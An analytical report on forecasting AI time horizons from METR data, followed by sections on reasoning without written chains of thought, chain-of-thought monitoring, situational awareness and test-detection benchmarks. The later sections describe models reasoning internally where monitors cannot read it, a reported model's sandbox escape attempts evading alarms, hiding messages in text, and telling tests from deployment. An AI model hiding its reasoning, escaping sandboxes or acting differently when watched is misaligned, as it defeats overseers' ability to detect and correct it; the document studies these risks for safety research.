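Testing whether a measured growth rate holds requires results from later models. METR published its first doubling time in March 2025, and the models released since then provide that test.

### The seven-month trend

The example that Kwa and colleagues used to compare errors in slope and level is itself a forecast. It starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024 and, at 218 days per doubling, reaches one working month 4.8 years later, in autumn 2029. Extending the same line to the release dates of later models gives these horizons:

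| Model | Released | Line from o1 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 min | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 11 h 59 min |

The estimates for all four models are above the line, the last by a factor of nearly five. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 alone would not justify rejecting the line, because its confidence interval starts below the line, at 1 hour 49 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, twice the line's value. The new tasks METR introduced in January 2026 may explain part of the last gap, but the other three estimates predate them.

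From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 102 days. At that pace it would reach one working month in early 2027, two and a half years sooner than in the example. It would take a nearly twentyfold error in o1's horizon to move the date that far. METR's January note reports a similar rate, with sixfold growth in the nine months after the original paper, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would have produced.

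The 2025 paper already showed signs of the change. The newest model it tested, o3, was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and an exploratory fit to models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. Kwa and colleagues gave little weight to the faster trend because it was based on so few models. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend would make 2027 or even late 2026 plausible. Using six years of data gave them a more precise slope than two years would have, but that precision did little to improve the forecast once the growth rate had changed.

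### Telling trend shapes apart

A faster recent trend implies different futures depending on which curve the forecaster extends. An exponential trend is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. A piecewise trend is two straight lines that meet at a break, so growth after the break is again exponential. A hyperbolic trend, horizon = c / (T − t), bends upwards and reaches infinity at date T. A sigmoid starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

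Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to complete every task that experts can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, growth must first become faster than exponential. They still chose an exponential curve because it accounted for at least 96% of the variation among their models, while a hyperbola and a straight line in hours fitted badly. They did not try more flexible curves, such as a double exponential. That curve includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit worse, and 12 models are too few to show whether its extra bend is real.

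The difficulty with a sigmoid is that its early part is almost an exponential. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and has been doubling every four months. Three curves that agree closely about the past continue like this:

| Months from today | Exponential | Sigmoid with a 64-hour ceiling | Sigmoid with a 640-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 12 | 8 h | 7.2 h | 7.9 h |
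| 24 | 64 h | 32 h | 58 h |
| 36 | 512 h | 57 h | 285 h |

After a year, the lower sigmoid is 10% below the exponential, a difference too small to detect in a single model's horizon. After three years, the two differ by a factor of nine. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve partly because, with data from only the left side, small differences in the data can yield "wildly different asymptotes". METR also sees no sign of a slowdown. But because the curves are so close early on, its data cannot rule out a ceiling a few doublings above the latest model.

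### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau might be close. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. The sigmoid's typical error on these models was 5 minutes, against 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

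This result depends on measuring errors in minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds adds less than 1 to the sum of squared errors, even though it is off by a factor of 30. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 17 minutes adds 289. The sigmoid therefore mostly fits the last few models. METR also did not choose its exponential to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

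The best models around the inflection date had horizons of just under two hours, so the sigmoid's ceiling was probably about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of the interval for the model's horizon is above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two sigmoids, which is harder to refute:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

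Here "base" is a language model's ability without special training in reasoning, "reasoning" is the improvement from that training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. Because the two multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the horizon growing after the base ability levels off. Growth looks exponential as long as new technologies of this kind keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version where all the sigmoids are equally steep, that growth slows as each technology matures and stops after the last. Actual growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the full model can match this only if reasoning has a steeper curve.

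The fit put the inflection point of the base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026, so the reasoning term could not double again after that. Five months later, in November, Kinniment and colleagues still reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The predicted slowdown has not appeared, though that is a short test and METR had changed its tasks. Ge and colleagues meant their models to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to be rigorous forecasts, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

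### Moss's reanalysis

Jonas Moss compared four trends in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using an item-response model in which ability changes with release date. The trends were a straight line in ability (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. Moss scored each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were nearly equal. The data did not support a power law slower than exponential. They also contained no information about when the horizon might become infinite, since the estimate stayed where Moss's starting assumption had put it.

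The fits agree about the past but give different average dates for future horizons:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon. The other three curves reach the shorter horizon within 10 months of one another and the longer one within 31 months. Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a horizon of one METR working month (167 hours) would come about nine months earlier.

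Kwa replied that METR's data from 2019 onwards would favour the straight line or a slightly bent power law. Moss then added the older models, and the scores still barely differed, although a single smooth trend fitted a visible bend poorly. Korenblit then fitted a piecewise trend and found a break in early 2024. Korenblit also combined the piecewise and straight trends, weighting them to predict as well as possible. The piecewise trend received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

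Other data suggest a break. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could have exaggerated growth while models were crossing it. But the leading models had crossed it by late 2024, and the horizon kept doubling every three to four months.

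Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The claim depends on distinguishing a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty (log-odds of 1.39). If half the tasks of that length are easier by 3 log-odds and half are harder by 3, the model succeeds on 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Its 80% horizon is therefore shorter for random tasks than for average ones. At 50%, the gains on easier tasks and losses on harder ones cancel, so the two horizons are the same. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for average tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, against METR's 15 minutes.

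Kwa and Barry answered that METR's figure is already close to the one for random tasks. METR fits its curve to results on all tasks, so variation in difficulty makes the curve flatter and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure success on average tasks. Barry's own model, which used random tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspects that Moss's horizons were so short because errors in estimated task lengths look like extra variation in difficulty. METR's March note likewise suggests that correcting for noise would raise 80% horizons, by perhaps 20%.

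The tenfold claim is therefore probably wrong. If it were right, it would delay the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on Moss's straight-line trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up.

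By 5 March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if METR could build tasks to measure it.

Measured in hours, the January forecast has so far been more accurate than its correction. Kinniment and colleagues' November figure of 27 hours is just above the January median, and at 3.6 months per doubling the horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of December. METR's new tasks complicate the comparison, because the correction started from a 12-hour estimate on the old ones. The correction implied 8.3-fold growth, from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about eightfold growth over the same period, so the pace Cotra expected matches METR's latest estimate. The 100-hour figure looks too high mainly because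 the 12-hour starting point, which Cotra knew was imprecise, does not fit the trend on the new tasks.

Some forecasts were too fast from the start. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve that grew faster than exponentially. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and a commenter there noted that the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released that November. In Naam's comparison a year later, the scenario's horizons were still about three times as long as those converted from benchmark scores.

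In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

Another forecast compares models with people instead of using a fixed success rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* put human-level performance on software tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 if the comparison is with stronger people. It argues that a fixed success rate understates progress on long tasks, because people often fail them too. In METR's original study, people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks but only 51% of attempts at the rest. The later date looks reasonable for coding and optimisation, where Kinniment and colleagues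 found that models usually match or beat skilled people, but it was too early for work that needs judgement.

Results since o1 support exponential growth in time horizons on METR's tasks, at a rate that roughly doubled around 2024, but they don't justify treating either rate as permanent. For forecasts spanning two or three doublings, a range of doubling times from 3.5 to 7 months is reasonable. Starting from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, that range implies a one-month horizon between late summer 2027 and mid-2028.

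### Growth tied to computing power

A forecaster cannot tell from a trend line alone what would make growth slow down or speed up. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) proposed growth in computing power, or compute, as a cause of the trend.

In their model, the horizon depends on the compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute,

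growth rate of the horizon = k · growth rate of compute

k is constant if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is constant because both compute and the horizon grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. If k is constant, halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models have nearly the same algorithms within each family but used different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. One slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, although the horizon levelled off somewhat in the largest models. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

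They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. In this forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than under simple extrapolation. The delay increases with the number of doublings needed after the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a target two doublings beyond the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one five doublings beyond it arrives 35 months late. The 80% horizon is delayed longer because it is more than two doublings behind the 50% horizon and therefore needs more doublings at the slower rate.

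Faster growth since 2025 has removed much of the delay for the 50% horizon, which may now reach a length of one month before compute growth slows. A slowdown could still delay longer horizons and higher success rates.

The model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on researchers' labour. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. Evidence against this assumption comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR found that Anthropic's progress over the preceding year was about twice as fast as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. The measure was an internal version of the Epoch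 Capabilities Index, so "twice as fast" is meaningful only if equal intervals on that scale represent equal amounts of progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is that a tenfold speed-up is currently needed.

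In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model, so that the horizon's growth depends on growth in both labour and compute. Rapid growth in AI labour could then offset slower growth in compute. Kwa and colleagues expected in 2025 that once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have, AI would automate much of AI research and the trend would speed up. Forecasts beyond 2028 depend on whether automated research can make up for slower growth in compute, which the horizons measured so far cannot show.

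## Time horizons for reasoning without written steps

Researchers have also measured time horizons for answering questions without writing out any reasoning, an ability that matters for safety. They published a horizon and its doubling time in June 2026. By September, one new model had exceeded their forecast for 2028 and solved so many of their questions that they could no longer measure its ability properly.

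### Why overseers read written reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), it can use each result in the next step. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two. Without a chain of thought, it has to do all of this internally before it writes "408".

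Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another. AISI describes how the monitor reviews both the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended this kind of monitoring as an imperfect but promising way to detect intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. A model that can work out a harmful plan internally doesn't have to write anything that would reveal the plan.

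A monitor that checks only a model's actions catches less. AISI tested one in simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

### The Think Fast study

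In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise *Think Fast*, a June study in which they and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The questions cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding a message in innocent-looking text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing out reasoning before they answered. The main analysis uses only questions with very short answers, because a model can reason within a long answer.

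The human time of a question is the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had these times, and the researchers ran small trials to measure them for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of measured times and had it estimate the missing ones. They then fitted success curves as Kwa and colleagues had done.

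Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. This horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. METR's horizons for software tasks grew about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning.

Leaving out any single model changed the growth rate little, and the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects. Using only questions with measured human times gave a doubling time of 349 days, so the central estimate doesn't depend on Claude's guesses. But the interval then ran from 166 to 1,883 days, which includes a doubling time of five years.

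The time horizon itself was even less certain than its growth rate. GPT-5.5's interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, more than six doublings, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers fewer than four.

Three minutes of human reasoning might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Ward and colleagues think it is probably too little for complicated long-term plans, such as colluding with other copies of the model. They don't claim that models hide such reasoning. Their horizon is a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could hide, because a model might also encode reasoning in text that looks harmless.

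### Reasoning tokens as a second unit

The study also measured the length of each question in reasoning tokens, which requires no human timing. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted every question eight times with written reasoning, and the question's length was the smallest number of reasoning tokens used in a successful attempt. If three attempts succeed after 900, 1,400 and 2,600 tokens and the other five fail, the length is 900 tokens. A model's token horizon is the length at which it answers half the questions correctly without a chain of thought.

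GPT-5.5's token horizon was about 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 English words. Measuring in tokens costs little, and researchers can apply the unit to a new question within minutes. It is also easy for an overseer to interpret, since it describes how much reasoning text o3-mini would write on a problem that GPT-5.5 can solve without writing any.

Token horizons doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. This interval is narrower than the one for human time, partly because the researchers allowed for errors in human times but treated token counts as exact. The two growth rates are compatible, but if the difference between them is real, a question that takes people ten times as long needs only about seven times as many tokens.

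The weakness of this anchor is that it depends on one model. The researchers had to drop every question that o3-mini never solved, so the scale stops at the limit of o3-mini's ability. This mattered little in June, when the tested models rarely solved such questions without a chain of thought, but it will matter more as models improve. A stronger reference model would extend the scale but change the unit, because models differ in how much they write. Researchers would have to run both reference models on the same questions to convert between the units. An anchor of this kind might still suit abilities for which measuring human time makes little sense, possibly including situational awareness.

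### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Four days later, members of the Think Fast team ran it on 37 of their benchmarks, 31 of them with short answers. They describe the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours but an 80% horizon of one minute. On that curve, the log-odds of success fall by just 0.19 each time the human time for a question doubles, which is below METR's minimum of 0.25. The curve also implies that Astra would answer 27% of questions that take people 96 hours, which is hard to believe. Resampling the data gave a median horizon of 7.2 hours and an interval with no upper limit, as happens when a model fails too few long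 tasks.

They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This brought the horizon of the fitted curve down from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The result depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add:

| Imaginary benchmarks, from 2 hours upwards | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
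| None | 7.2 h | 13 min to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 h | 9 min to 219 h |
| 3 | 39 min | 9 min to 4.9 h |
| 10 | 21 min | 8 to 57 min |
| 20 | 16 min | 7 to 37 min |

The researchers chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks. They argue that success on very long questions would be surprising because Astra solves only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are much shorter. A commenter objected that the assumption contradicts the fitted curve, which predicts about 50% success on two-hour questions. The researchers replied that the curve isn't informative either when so many tasks are saturated, but conceded that their method wasn't very principled.

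They concluded that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The lower limit is much better supported than the upper. Across the 24 combinations of number and length they tried, the lower limit stayed between 6 and 11 minutes, while the upper limit ranged from 28 minutes to 219 hours.

Leaving out saturated benchmarks gives a horizon of about nine minutes, but it doesn't solve the problem because it removes the questions on which Astra does best. Comparing individual benchmarks has the same bias. Sixteen of them yield a usable horizon for Astra, and the median is only two to three minutes, no better than GPT-5.5's overall result.

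### The size of the jump

Astra's range of 8 minutes to one hour is 1.4 to 4.3 doublings above GPT-5.5's three minutes, and the more likely range of 15 to 40 minutes is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings above it. The fitted doubling time was about a year, so the more likely range represents between two and four years of expected progress.

The data in Think Fast end in April 2026, four to five months before Astra's release. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon should have grown from three minutes to about four by the release. Even at the fastest rate in the study's interval, it would have been under six minutes.

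Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra passed the 2028 figure three months after the study appeared, even if its true horizon is only 8 minutes. If its true horizon is in the middle of the likely range, Astra has also reached the 2030 figure.

Scores on individual benchmarks show that Astra is better than GPT-5.5, but the horizons alone can't, because GPT-5.5's wide interval includes all of Astra's range. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, accuracy rose from 28% to 92%. Some of the gain may come from a new prompt, which instructed Astra to answer from "immediate recall" and drew out more of its ability. The researchers doubt that this affects their conclusions.

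The estimate is clearest for mathematics. Astra solved 77% of the competition problems in the collection without written steps, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time problem length doubles, as they do on average on METR's tasks, that gain corresponds to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon. Astra's estimated horizon on these problems is 24 minutes, with a resampling interval of 17 to 41 minutes.

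AISI's own tests support this. AISI first estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes, a figure cited in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. In December, according to 凤凰网, AISI reported that Astra could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model it had previously tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. The increase from 6 to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

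Even these figures may understate what Astra can do without meaningful written steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem raised Astra's accuracy by 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more tokens over which to compute. But the same trick lowered Astra's score on a test of strategic scheming.

### Whether the faster growth will last

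Whether Astra marks a new growth rate or a single step up depends on what caused the jump. Mills mentions a press report that a new technique OpenAI used may have made the model's reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. The Stack reports that Astra more often produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought. OpenAI is confident that architecture changes did not cause this, and found that it correlates with the ability to do tasks without written steps.

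OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to do so, also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain architectures. If better pretraining is the main cause of the rise in the time horizon, the horizon could keep rising with each new generation of base models, but in irregular steps. A trend line through 14 models released over seven years would then predict the next twelve months poorly.

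### What remains of the four properties

The measure is still anchored in human time, though an AI model estimated many of the times, and it is now also anchored in tokens. Its headroom lasted three months after publication. By comparison, METR enlarged its first collection of tasks after ten months of use.

The smooth success curve broke down when the headroom ran out, and it had been doubtful from the start. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take under a minute or about an hour, but poorly on five-minute ones. Few of the short-answer benchmarks have questions longer than half an hour, so the effect of a question's length is hard to separate from the effect of its type. Astra's results are even more uneven. The fitted doubling time of about a year describes models up to GPT-5.5, but it failed its first test on a later model. Astra's horizon is too uncertain to establish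 a new rate.

Longer questions would restore the headroom, and the researchers also want question lengths to vary more within each benchmark. Such questions are harder to find than long tasks for METR's collection, because they must take a person hours and still have an answer of a few words. A software project takes hours but doesn't qualify, because a model can reason in the comments of the program it writes. Mathematics problems meet both conditions, so researchers can still measure the horizon there. But a forecast based on them would be weaker evidence of whether a model can plan an escape without writing the plan down.

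## Situational-awareness tests with known answers

Several research groups have tested situational awareness directly, using questions and tasks with known answers. None of them measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. They report percentages, counts of solved tasks, or how well a model distinguishes test transcripts from real ones.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024, with more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, a page that shows models' results question by question, lists its seven categories:

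| Category | What a typical question requires |
|---|---|
| Facts | Knowing how language models work, and answering as an AI where a person's answer would differ |
| Influence | Judging what a language model can affect |
| Stages | Deciding whether a text comes from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment |
| Introspection | Counting the tokens into which the model would divide three rare words |
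| Self-recognition | Matching two new passages to the two unnamed writers of earlier ones |
| Identity leverage | Following an instruction that depends on which model is reading it |
| Anti-imitation | Producing an output that differs from what imitating human text would give |

"Situational awareness" can mean self-knowledge, but Tang, Chu and colleagues (2024) use it in *Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* to mean perceiving a situation and anticipating what happens next.

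Most later results come from SAD-mini, a short version with 2,904 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the guide to a UK government implementation, explains that an answer in an unusable format earns the credit that a random guess would earn on average. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, 30 wrongly and 10 in an unusable format scores 62.5%.

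Inspect Evals reran two models from 2024 and got results close to those of Laine and colleagues:

| SAD-mini task | Questions | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ between people and AIs | 1,200 | 60% | 95% |
| Facts about language models | 249 | 79% | 86% |
| Influence | 255 | 58% | 84% |
| Four stages of development | 800 | 30% | 47% |
| Testing or deployment | 400 | 50% | 52% |

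Opus had a prompt reminding it that it is a language model and Haiku did not, so the gap between their scores does not reflect ability alone. The differences between tasks are more informative. Opus already knew nearly all the answers that distinguish an AI from a person, but it was barely better than chance at telling testing from deployment. Evaluators worry most about the ability to tell testing from deployment, and an overall score can hide how well a model does it.

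TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a public tracker, lists SAD-mini scores for 23 models, including 67% for Claude 3 Opus and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5. The tracker belongs to two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, which announced it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*.

Claude Opus 4.5's overall score of 85% must include progress on recognising the source of a text, which the two stages tasks test. Even with perfect scores on the other three tasks, a model needs an average of about 63% on the stages tasks to reach 85% overall, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 49% on them in the UK rerun. The improvement could be much larger. If Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85% on every task, it improved by 36 points on the stages tasks and became slightly worse at some of the others.

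Laine and colleagues did not rank the questions by difficulty in advance. Stanford AIMS Lab ranks them afterwards by the share of models that answered correctly. Counting tokens ranks as very hard, with solve rates of 10% and 20% on two sample questions. But solve rates are a poor measure of difficulty. One self-recognition question with two options has a solve rate of 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which probably reflects the luck of a few models. Other questions ask a model to predict its own earlier output, so the correct answer differs between models and the question has no single difficulty.

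Scores on SAD may also measure something broader than situational awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that they correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. But general ability doesn't seem to explain SAD scores fully. In the tracker's results, DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, scores 56%, while a GPT-4 version from June 2023 scores 61%.

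### Google DeepMind's eleven tasks

A model can know that it runs under certain restrictions without being able to do anything about them. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published 11 tasks that require a model to act on such knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes them as tests of whether a model can reason about itself as an agent within its deployment environment. The model must work out facts about its own limits, tools and files. To finish a task, it often has to notice that one of its settings restricts it and change that setting.

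Google normally gives each model 50 attempts at each task, with a scaffold that prompts the model to reason and reflect. Google reports a normalised score for each task and the number of tasks solved.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that the models Phuong and colleagues tested failed, and it rates their tasks as a more valid test than the studies with positive results. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the 11 tasks, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think solved three tasks in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro also solved three that November. It did notably better than earlier models on two tasks, but Google DeepMind found no consistent improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

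Other abilities improved a great deal between those two generations. The Gemini 2.5 models solved six of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Either this practical kind of situational awareness doesn't automatically rise with technical skill, or the 11 situational-awareness tasks are too coarse to detect the rise.

There are good reasons to suspect the second. A model with a true success rate as high as about 6% could plausibly score zero in 50 attempts. A model could therefore improve from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 50 and still score zero, so a test on which most tasks yield zero cannot distinguish weak models from one another. If we treat the 11 tasks as a sample of all possible tasks of this kind, success on three is compatible with a true share between 6% and 61%.

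The count also depends on the rule for passing. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, so it would probably pass under a rule that requires one success but not under a rule that requires success in most attempts. TakeOverBench chose SAD for its tracker partly because 11 tasks are too few to show gradual progress.

Google DeepMind uses the results to judge whether a model has reached the capability level for combined stealth and situational awareness in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The definition gives no number of tasks or success rate, so forecasters have no numerical threshold to extend a trend to.

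### Telling test transcripts from real ones

To study evaluation awareness, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell the two kinds apart.

To score such answers, researchers first need a number for how much each transcript looks like a test to the model. They can ask the model several questions about the transcript and use the share of answers that indicate a test. They then choose a threshold and treat every transcript above it as a test. A higher threshold flags fewer real conversations but misses more tests. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of tests caught against the share of real conversations wrongly flagged at every threshold.

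The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Suppose three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The test transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible test-real pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

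AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if mentioning evaluation in the question raises a model's score for every transcript by the same amount. It also doesn't depend on the share of tests in the collection. This makes collections easier to compare, but it means AUROC doesn't measure how often a model is right when it flags a conversation as a test. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, 89% of its flags are correct. If one in a thousand is a test, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, so a model with a high AUROC may still be wrong about nearly every conversation it flags in ordinary use.

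The best AUROC in the study by Needham and colleagues was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. A successor to the study, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), reports these figures. Familiarity may explain part of the success. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that a model may recognise a public benchmark because it memorised the questions during training, without inferring anything about its current situation.

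### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues assembled 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's models the newest scored highest:

| Company | AUROC, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

These sequences are weak evidence of growth over time. The first model in Anthropic's sequence, Claude Haiku 4.5, is smaller than the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, so much of the increase could come from size. The order of the top two is also uncertain, because Sonnet scored slightly higher than Opus on a smaller set of transcripts.

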